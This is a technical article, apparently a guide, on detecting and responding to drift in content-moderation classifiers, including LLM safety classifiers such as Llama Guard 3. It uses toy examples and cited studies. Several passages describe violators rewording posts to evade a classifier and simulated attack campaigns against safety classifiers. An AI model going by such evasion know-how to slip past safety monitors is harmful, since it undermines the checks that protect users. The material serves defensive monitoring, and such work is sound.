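*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the share of unsafe posts rises from 20% to 35% and the ECE rises from 0.01 to 0.15. These numbers are invented and close to the worst possible case. If the scores were calibrated at 20% and only the prevalence changed, the ECE could reach 0.15 only if the classifier gave every post the same score. In the toy stream, where violations doubled, the ECE rises from 0 to 0.027.

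All these methods assume that violating posts still look the way they did. A new kind of scam breaks that assumption, and the formulas then give a precise but wrong answer. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) therefore treats a change in prevalence as one possible explanation and uses the observed default rate to test whether that explanation fits the errors. A content platform would likewise need some new labels before relying on the correction.

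### A changed rule or meaning

Rewriting a rule doesn't change the classifier's scores. Suppose the new rule bans a type of advertisement, and 500 of the permitted posts that score 0.01 are of this type. The number of wrong decisions rises from 315 to 815, while average confidence stays at 0.9685.

A change in meaning can have the same effect. The emojis that abusers posted at Black footballers in 2021 were harmless in most other posts, so a classifier trained on earlier posts was unlikely to give them a high score. If people suddenly use such an emoji much more often, a check on the content may reveal the increase but won't show that the emoji has become an insult.

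*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this by adding artificial changes to about 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset and monitoring the inputs, the scores and the model's uncertainty. The combined monitor detected every change that affected the inputs. It never detected the change that altered which transactions were fraudulent but left the inputs alone, as the impossibility result in the previous section predicts. Fraudsters have a reason to cause this kind of change because they benefit from looking like ordinary customers.

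### An earlier filter that removes the easy posts

Average confidence can also fall because another part of the system starts handling some of the easy posts. Suppose the toy platform adds a lightweight filter that approves 6,000 of the 9,000 posts that would score 0.01, leaving the classifier with only the other 4,000. The classifier's average confidence falls to 0.936. Its error rate rises from 3.15% to 6.4%, so the lower average is correct. But the two stages together still make 315 mistakes, 60 in the filter and 255 in the classifier, and users notice no difference.

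The mean violation score more than doubles, from 0.0585 to 0.131, and a platform could mistake this for a surge in violations. If the filter later breaks and the easy posts return, both averages go back to their old values, and the breakdown looks like an improvement. The platform can avoid both mistakes by recording how many posts each stage receives.

Splitting the average by language could mislead here. If the filter removes easy posts equally in every language, the whole fall will appear within the language groups, as if posts in each language had become harder. It would appear as a change of mix only if the grouping matched what the filter does, such as separating accounts with a good record from those without one.

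### A new model, prompt or recalibration

Some updates can change the scores without changing the decisions. If the toy platform applied a temperature of 2, the scores of 0.01, 0.30 and 0.95 would become 0.09, 0.40 and 0.81. Average confidence would drop to 0.8845, by far the largest fall yet, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would make the same 315 mistakes. A system that removes posts only above 0.90 would now send the 300 flagged posts to reviewers. The toy scores were calibrated, so this update would make their calibration worse. For an overconfident classifier, the same fall would be an improvement because it would bring average confidence closer to true accuracy.

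Replacing the model changes what a score means, often by a lot. The ECEs of the language models that Hu compared ranged from about 0.13 to 0.37, so averages from before and after a replacement aren't comparable until the platform has calibrated both models on the same posts. An update can also have opposite effects on different content. Iqbal and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-9B with Nimble-9B, which its developers made by training Qwen3.5-9B further. Nimble was better calibrated at recognising what users wanted from a message, but it was worse calibrated on financial sentiment, where its macro-F1 score was also 12 points lower.

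Even a change of prompt may affect a classifier's decisions as well as its confidence. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 9.6 macro-F1 points higher on financial sentiment when only the format of the question changed. An operator who sees confidence move after a prompt change should compare the old and new decisions on the same posts before assuming that only confidence has changed.

### When errors rise and confidence does not fall

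Suppose 285 of the 300 posts scored at 0.95 are violations, and the people who wrote the 300 posts learn which words the classifier reacts to. They reword their posts, and all 300 now score 0.01.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean violation score | 0.0585 | 0.0303 |
| Average decision confidence | 0.9685 | 0.9697 |
| Flagged posts | 300 | 0 |
| False alarms | 15 | 0 |
| Misses | 300 | 585 |
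| Wrong decisions | 315 | 585 |

The classifier now catches nothing, and the number of violations is the same. Yet every figure that the platform can see without labels suggests successful enforcement. Violations appear to have halved, and the classifier is slightly more confident than before. A fall to zero flags would make most operators suspicious, but a smaller drop is easier to overlook. If only half of the posts were reworded, flags would fall to 150, average confidence would be 0.9691, and the classifier would make about 450 wrong decisions.

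Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, measured a milder case. They trained a classifier on older comments from Civil Comments and tested it on comments from 2017. They tracked confidence using entropy, which is 0 when the classifier is certain and 1 when the score is 0.5. Average entropy rose by only 0.0065, so average confidence barely changed. The mean toxicity score and the share of flagged comments fell by about 0.001 each. But missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments, rose by 1.2 percentage points, and attacks on people's identity became more common by about three percentage points. The extra misses may reflect a larger number of toxic comments rather than a worse classifier, because it still found 84.5% of toxic comments, close to the 85% it was tuned to find.

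Confidence did fall in their second test. They trained a classifier on older toxic comments and tested it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to expose classifiers' weaknesses. Entropy rose by 0.22, misses rose by 13 percentage points as a share of all posts, and accuracy was only 56%. Posts written to fool a classifier may therefore lower its confidence instead of causing confident errors, but a platform can't count on that.

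When Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues replaced their detector with another, MetaHateBERT, mixed language slightly reduced the share of posts in the uncertain middle band, from 46.3% to 44.3%, but raised the share of harmless posts flagged from 2.9% to 43.6%. A platform that tracked only the number of uncertain posts would have mistaken this for a small improvement.

### What the average alone can support

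Side by side, the toy examples show how loosely the average and the number of mistakes are connected.

| Change | Average decision confidence | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (first day) | 0.9685 | 315 |
| More difficult posts, scores still calibrated | 0.9387 | 613 |
| Twice as many violations | 0.9622 | 614 |
| New rule | 0.9685 | 815 |
| Earlier filter | 0.936 | 315 |
| Temperature of 2 | 0.8845 | 315 |
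| Reworded violations | 0.9697 | 585 |

The two largest falls in average confidence come with no additional mistakes, and average confidence does not fall when mistakes increase the most. More difficult posts and twice as many violations lead to almost the same number of mistakes, but the more difficult posts lower average confidence nearly five times as much.

A fall in average confidence by itself shows only that the posts now being averaged have scores that support the system's decisions less strongly than before. If the platform also knows that posts are still selected for the classifier in the same way and that the software and thresholds are unchanged, it can conclude that the content has changed. To conclude that accuracy has fallen by the same amount, it must also know that the scores are still calibrated. The platform can't tell from the average whether violations have increased,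 whether the extra mistakes are misses or false alarms, or whether the rule still means what it meant when the classifier was trained. It can conclude even less from a steady average, which is equally consistent with a stable system and with one that users have learned to evade.

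## Detecting a real decline and responding to it

Only human labels can show how many violations a classifier passes with high confidence. Because labels are expensive, a platform can track the scores continuously to decide when to look more closely. It also needs to label a small random sample all the time, in case a decline doesn't show up in the scores.

### Comparing new posts with a reference period

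A monitor compares recent posts with a *reference period*, a stretch of normal operation for which the platform has labels. For each language, rule and verdict, it should record the average score and the share of posts in each score band. It should also record how many posts reach each stage of the system, and which model, prompt and thresholds were in use.

One common way to summarise a change in the score distribution is the population stability index (PSI):

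PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

summed over the score bands. According to Solozobov, financial firms typically treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, although this cut-off has no theoretical basis or known error rate. The toy stream shows how little it says about harm.

| Change from the first day | PSI | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 315 |
| More difficult posts | 0.116 | 613 |
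| Earlier filter removes easy posts | 0.165 | 315 |
| Users reword half of the flagged posts | 0.011 | 450 |

None of the changes reaches 0.2, and the harmless one comes closest.

Tracking groups separately helps when a change affects only one of them. DriftGuard, the system that Xin and colleagues tested on comments from 2017, tracks seven statistics and calls for an update if any of them passes its threshold. The general change in wording, measured from short sequences of characters, was 0.08, far below its threshold of 0.30. Three other statistics passed theirs: the share of comments attacking someone's identity, the average severity of those attacks, and the share of comments that were toxic but missed. All three depended on human labels, so the test is better evidence for labelling than for tracking scores. For live use, Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes such as delayed reviews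 or disagreement between models, but did not test them.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

A 5% chance of a false alarm is reasonable for a test run once, but if a platform runs the test every day on independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 79%. A *sequential test* limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often the operator checks the results.

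One simple version keeps a running total. Suppose 5% of posts normally have low confidence, and the platform wants to detect a rise to 10%. Each low-confidence post adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 to the total, and every other post subtracts 0.054, though the total can't go below zero. At the normal rate the total tends to fall, but at the higher rate it rises by about 0.021 per post on average, so an alarm set at 8 would sound after roughly 390 posts. A higher alarm level gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a change. Operators can choose the level by simulating many streams in which nothing has changed.

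A platform that monitors 20 languages under ten rules, with separate tests for flagged and passed posts, runs 400 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the platform should expect 20 false alarms that year. To reduce that number, it can use stricter limits for each test or monitor only the groups where a decline would do the most harm.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, designed a sequential test that tries to ignore harmless changes. They train a second model to predict the main model's errors and use labelled data to choose a cut-off above which most predictions of a large error are right. In production, the test tracks the share of items above the cut-off. For a classifier, it raises an alarm when

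share selected now − share selected in the reference period although the decision was right

is greater than the share selected in the reference period whose decision was wrong, by more than a tolerance and a margin for chance.

The test assumes that the second model does not start to select more correct decisions. Suppose the toy platform selects the posts that score 0.30. In the reference period these are 7% of all posts, with right decisions on 4.9% and wrong ones on 2.1%. If 1,000 more posts score 0.30 and all of them are permitted, the classifier is right about them, but the test estimates that selected posts with wrong decisions make up 17% − 4.9% = 12.1% of all posts. The true share is still 2.1%. Amoukou and colleagues reduce this risk by allowing at most 20% of the selected items to be low-error ones in the labelled data. A classifier's own calibrated confidence can't meet that limit,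 because with a threshold of 0.5 no score has more than half of its decisions wrong. The second model therefore needs information that the score does not contain.

On artificial changes to four tabular datasets, the test detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler test based on the average predicted error detected 67%, with 41% false alarms. On US census data from different states and years, where the changes were natural, the main test detected only 48% of the harmful changes, but 1.9% of its alarms were false. A platform could therefore put more trust in an alarm from this test than in the absence of one.

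### Separate monitors for passed and flagged posts

Errors among passed posts are misses, and errors among flagged posts are false alarms. Combining the two groups into one error rate hides changes in the smaller one. In the toy stream, if the share of flags that are wrong rises from 5% to 40%, the overall error rate rises only from 3.15% to 4.2%.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a monitor based on this distinction. The method, RCV, adds two small models, called probes, to an existing safety classifier, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" verdicts. Each probe reads the classifier's internal values (4,096 for Llama Guard 3) and estimates the probability that the verdict agrees with the operator's written policy. If the probability is below 0.5, RCV reverses the verdict.

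The corrections increased agreement with the policy for all three classifiers on both datasets tested, and caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. Separate probes did better than one shared probe in all 60 comparisons. Probes that read only the classifier's score caught 10 to 48 percentage points fewer of the missed items. Many of the missed items had confident "safe" scores, but the classifier's internal values still contained signs of a problem.

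RCV also uses these probes for monitoring. For each verdict, it counts the items whose probability of being right is below 0.5 and those below 0.95, and feeds each count into a running total like the one above. The first 2,000 items set the normal rates. Sandoval and Topcu then simulated 4,000 clean streams of 19,000 items and set the alarm levels to allow a generous 30% chance of a false alarm per stream.

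To test detection, they removed ten categories of harm from the probes' training data and treated each as a simulated attack campaign against Llama Guard 3. After 2,000 ordinary items, each campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 items. They ran each campaign ten times and compared RCV with two other monitors. One was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative score distributions. The other counted items below a confidence cut-off, as in average thresholded confidence.

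| Monitor | Runs with the campaign detected | Median share of traffic at the alarm | False alarms in 90 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCV | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 |
| Test on the score distribution | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 |
| Count below a confidence cut-off | not reported | not reported | 90 |

RCV's median alarm came about 7,300 items into the campaign, after about 420 campaign items had arrived. The score-distribution test took about 1,200 more items, including roughly 150 from the campaign. But it raised no false alarms and requires only the scores, so many platforms would reasonably prefer it. RCV's lead might also shrink if its alarm levels were strict enough to give equally few false alarms.

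The confidence cut-off failed because the share of low-confidence items was 6.1% in the data used to set the alarm and 7.3% in the clean test traffic. This small, harmless difference set off the alarm every time.

In all ten campaigns, most of the classifier's errors were missed harmful items, and every first alarm came from the monitor for "safe" verdicts. Sandoval and Topcu therefore built two more campaigns from harmless items that the classifier blocked. RCV detected both in all ten runs, at a median of 5.7% of traffic, and every first alarm came from the monitor for "unsafe" verdicts. An operator can therefore use the source of an alarm to decide which kind of mistake to look for.

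### Repairs after an alarm

After an alarm, RCV requests 300 labels drawn from the current mix of traffic and retrains the probes without changing the classifier. It then tests the result on a separate set of 300 labelled items. The repair passes if the share of unsafe items caught has fallen by no more than five percentage points from its level before the campaign, and the false-alarm rate has risen by no more than five points. If the repair fails, RCV requests more labels, up to four rounds in total.

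Under this procedure, 79 of 100 simulated episodes ended in a successful repair, 64 of them in the first round. The median number of labels used was 600, including those for testing. When Sandoval and Topcu removed the limit on labels, 87 episodes succeeded.

A repair could count as "successful" without improving anything. Among the 79 repairs, the new probes caught more unsafe items than the old ones in 44 cases, the same number in 27 and fewer in eight. The median improvement was 1.4 percentage points, so many of the old probes may already have been good enough. The test was also imprecise, because the share of unsafe items caught typically varied by three to seven points through chance alone, about as much as the tolerance. In one episode that had failed every round, Sandoval and Topcu retrained the classifier itself and then tested several versions on a larger set of 2,820 items. The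 original classifier with a retrained probe also passed, so the earlier failure had come from the small test.

Another experiment ran five series of attack campaigns. After each repair, the monitor used the new mix of traffic, including the attack, as its baseline. In two of the series, the last campaign raised no alarm. By then, attacks made up 43% and 54% of the baseline traffic. A platform can avoid this by keeping the original reference period and comparing new traffic with both that period and a recent one.

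The results come from simulated changes in English text, and Sandoval and Topcu tested detection on only one classifier. RCV needs access to the classifier's internal values, which companies that sell classifiers over the internet rarely provide. The labels came from a language model, GPT-5-Nano, whose agreement with human labels on this dataset was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

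### Why the platform needs a random audit sample

Reviewers already label many posts, but they see only the ones the system sends them. In the toy stream, those are the posts that score 0.30. If violators reword their posts so that they score 0.01, reviewers don't see them and still find that 30% of their queue breaks the rule, so their labels don't reveal the change.

User reports don't fill this gap. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to violating content. They note that people under-report many harms and don't report violating content they were looking for. At Pinterest, the measured share correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

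An *audit sample* gives every post a known chance of selection, including those that the classifier passed with high confidence. If the error rate is about p, the number of labels needed to measure it to within h, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / h².

Measuring a 6% error rate to within two percentage points takes about 540 labels, and measuring it to within one point takes four times as many. Smaller groups need their own samples. If a tenth of the posts are in one language, 540 random labels include only about 54 from that language, and the margin for that language grows to more than six points.

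The best sample depends on the failure the platform is looking for. To detect reworded violations, it should label posts from the lowest score band. In a sample of 300, it would normally find about three violations, because 1% of these posts break the rule. If all the flagged posts were reworded, it would find about 12. An alarm set at eight or more violations would have about a 1% chance of sounding when nothing was wrong, and would detect the rewording 92% of the time. If the 300 labels were spread over the whole stream, an alarm with a similar false-alarm rate would detect the rewording only about half the time.

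Reviewers' labelling mistakes matter most when violations are rare. If reviewers wrongly mark 2% of permitted posts as violations, they will report about nine violations in a normal sample of 300, enough to set off the alarm. The platform should therefore get a second opinion on every reported violation in this band. Pinterest, which uses a language model for most of its labels, takes a similar precaution. After an alert, it relabels the same sample and asks specialists to check the items that most influence the estimate before concluding that anything has changed.

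### Choosing some posts more often than others

When violations are rare, a random sample of posts consists mostly of permitted ones. Pinterest selects posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, then corrects for this in the result by counting a post with ten times the usual chance of selection a tenth as much. With the same number of labels, this selection method produced 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as selecting by views alone. Pinterest can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to the normal level using 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy.

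The correction keeps the estimate accurate on average, but a single estimate can be far off. If the sample includes few posts with low risk scores, each one represents many others, and a single violation among these sampled posts can greatly raise the estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) found a similar problem when survey respondents were chosen by a model's uncertainty. Very uneven chances of selection made the estimate less precise than one from a simple random sample.

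*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) describes a method that reduces this risk by dividing the items into groups and giving each group a share of the labels in proportion to its size. Within each group, the method favours items that are more likely to be wrong. With 100 labels on a dataset of handwritten digits, the average squared error of the estimated error rate was about nine times smaller than with random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling, while favouring likely errors without groups was slightly worse than random sampling. On another set of digits, however, favouring likely errors without groups did better than the combined method. For moderation, the main advantage is the guaranteed share for each group, which ensures that people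 check some of the confidently passed posts.

### Combining a few labels with many scores

The audit sample also becomes more informative if the platform combines it with the scores of all the other posts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method. To estimate an error rate, it starts with the average predicted error over all posts, which is one minus average decision confidence, and then corrects it:

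estimated error rate = average predicted error over all posts + (actual error rate in the sample − average predicted error in the sample).

On the later day of the toy stream, the average predicted error is 6.1%. Suppose that in a sample of 540 posts the average predicted error is 6.0%, but people find that 8.0% of the decisions are wrong. The estimated error rate is then 6.1% + (8.0% − 6.0%) = 8.1%. The term in brackets is the classifier's average overconfidence, so the platform can also use the same labels to check calibration.

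The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of (actual − predicted error) / n + variance of predicted error / N),

where n is the number of labelled posts and N the number of unlabelled ones. With labels alone, the margin is 1.96 × √(variance of actual error / n). The method therefore helps when the predictions explain much of the variation in the outcome.

Combining the labels with the classifier's scores only slightly improves the estimate of the later day's error rate. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, 540 labels combined with the scores are only as precise as about 670 labels alone, because the scores are poor predictors of which particular decisions are wrong. The method is more useful for estimating the prevalence of violating posts. The violation scores separate violating from permitted posts fairly well, so combining them with the same 540 labels gives the precision of about 1,060 labels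 alone.

Badly calibrated scores don't bias the estimate, but they can widen its margin of error. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes PPI++, a later version that adjusts the weight given to predictions so that they never make the estimate less precise than labels alone. All these methods require labelled and unlabelled posts to come from the same stream, so last month's labels can't correct this month's scores if the content has changed.

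### What to do after an alarm

The platform should start with quick checks that need no labels. It can compare the current model, prompt, thresholds and number of posts at each stage with its records. It can also run a stored set of old posts through the current system. If their scores have changed, the software has changed, though other things may have changed too. The platform can then undo the update or compare the old and new decisions on those posts.

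If the software is unchanged, the platform can limit the damage while the cause is still unknown by sending more posts from the affected language or topic to human reviewers and requiring a higher score for automatic removal there. If the review queue is already full, the platform needs a temporary default for uncertain posts, such as showing them to fewer people. Widening the range of scores sent to review won't catch violations that score 0.01, so it can't replace an audit.

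The platform should then label an audit sample from every score band in the affected group, with two independent labels for at least some of the posts. The share of violations in each band helps identify the cause. The table shows what a large audit of the toy stream would find in three cases.

| Violation score | First day | Twice as many violations | Overconfident scores | Reworded violations |
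|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 2% | 9% | 4% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 48% | 40% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 98% | 81% | no posts left |
| Remedy | none | correct for prevalence | recalibrate | retrain |

When violations become more common but look the same as before, their share rises in every score band, and flags become more accurate. Flags become less accurate if scores are overconfident, and the classifier misses more violations. A new kind of violation may affect only the lowest band. Recalibration would then raise the score of every post in that band from 0.01 to 0.04, which would make the forecast of errors accurate but wouldn't help find the violations.

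If reviewers often disagree about the same posts, the platform should clarify the rule and collect new labels under it before retraining. If the scores are still calibrated and the content is just harder to classify, the thresholds should change only if the harm from a mistake or the burden of a review has changed, for example because reviewers have become scarce. If automatic decisions are wrong too often and the problem can't be fixed quickly, the platform should suspend them for the affected group. In the toy example, automatic removal is worse than review once more than 10% of removals are wrong.

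Retraining takes the most work, and how well it works depends on the choice of examples. When DriftGuard detects a change, it retrains its classifier on 800 labelled examples. Of these, 60% are toxic comments that the classifier is likely to miss, with extra weight on attacks on identity. Another 25% are harmless comments with high scores, and the rest are uncertain cases. On DynaHate, the collection written to expose classifiers' weaknesses, this retraining raised the share of toxic posts caught from 71% to 85%. Retraining on 800 random examples raised it to 82%.

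Part of this gain probably came from new thresholds. Xin and colleagues used the new data to choose thresholds for the retrained models but kept the original model's old threshold. They did not test the original model with a new one. Macro-F1 barely changed, as one would expect if the classifier mainly flagged more posts. The comparison with random examples is also doubtful. The published figures imply that about 55% of the test posts were toxic for one method and 43% for the other, although both were supposed to use the same test set.

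### Why restoring automation should not come first

When confidence falls, the system sends more posts to human reviewers, and managers may want to lower the decision confidence required for automatic decisions. On the later day of the toy stream, 1,700 posts go to reviewers instead of 700, and coverage falls from 93% to 83%. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 raises coverage to 100% and empties the review queue.

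The system then passes all 1,700 posts, including 510 violations, so wrong automatic decisions rise from 103 to 613. With the toy costs, the misses cost 2,550, while reviewing the posts would have cost 1,700. Reviewers also stop labelling these posts, so the platform loses the evidence that would show whether the change was a mistake.

Lowering the thresholds is the right response when the first check shows that an update has only rescaled the scores. For example, if someone applied a temperature of 2 to the toy stream's scores, lowering the removal threshold from 0.90 to 0.75 would restore exactly the old decisions.
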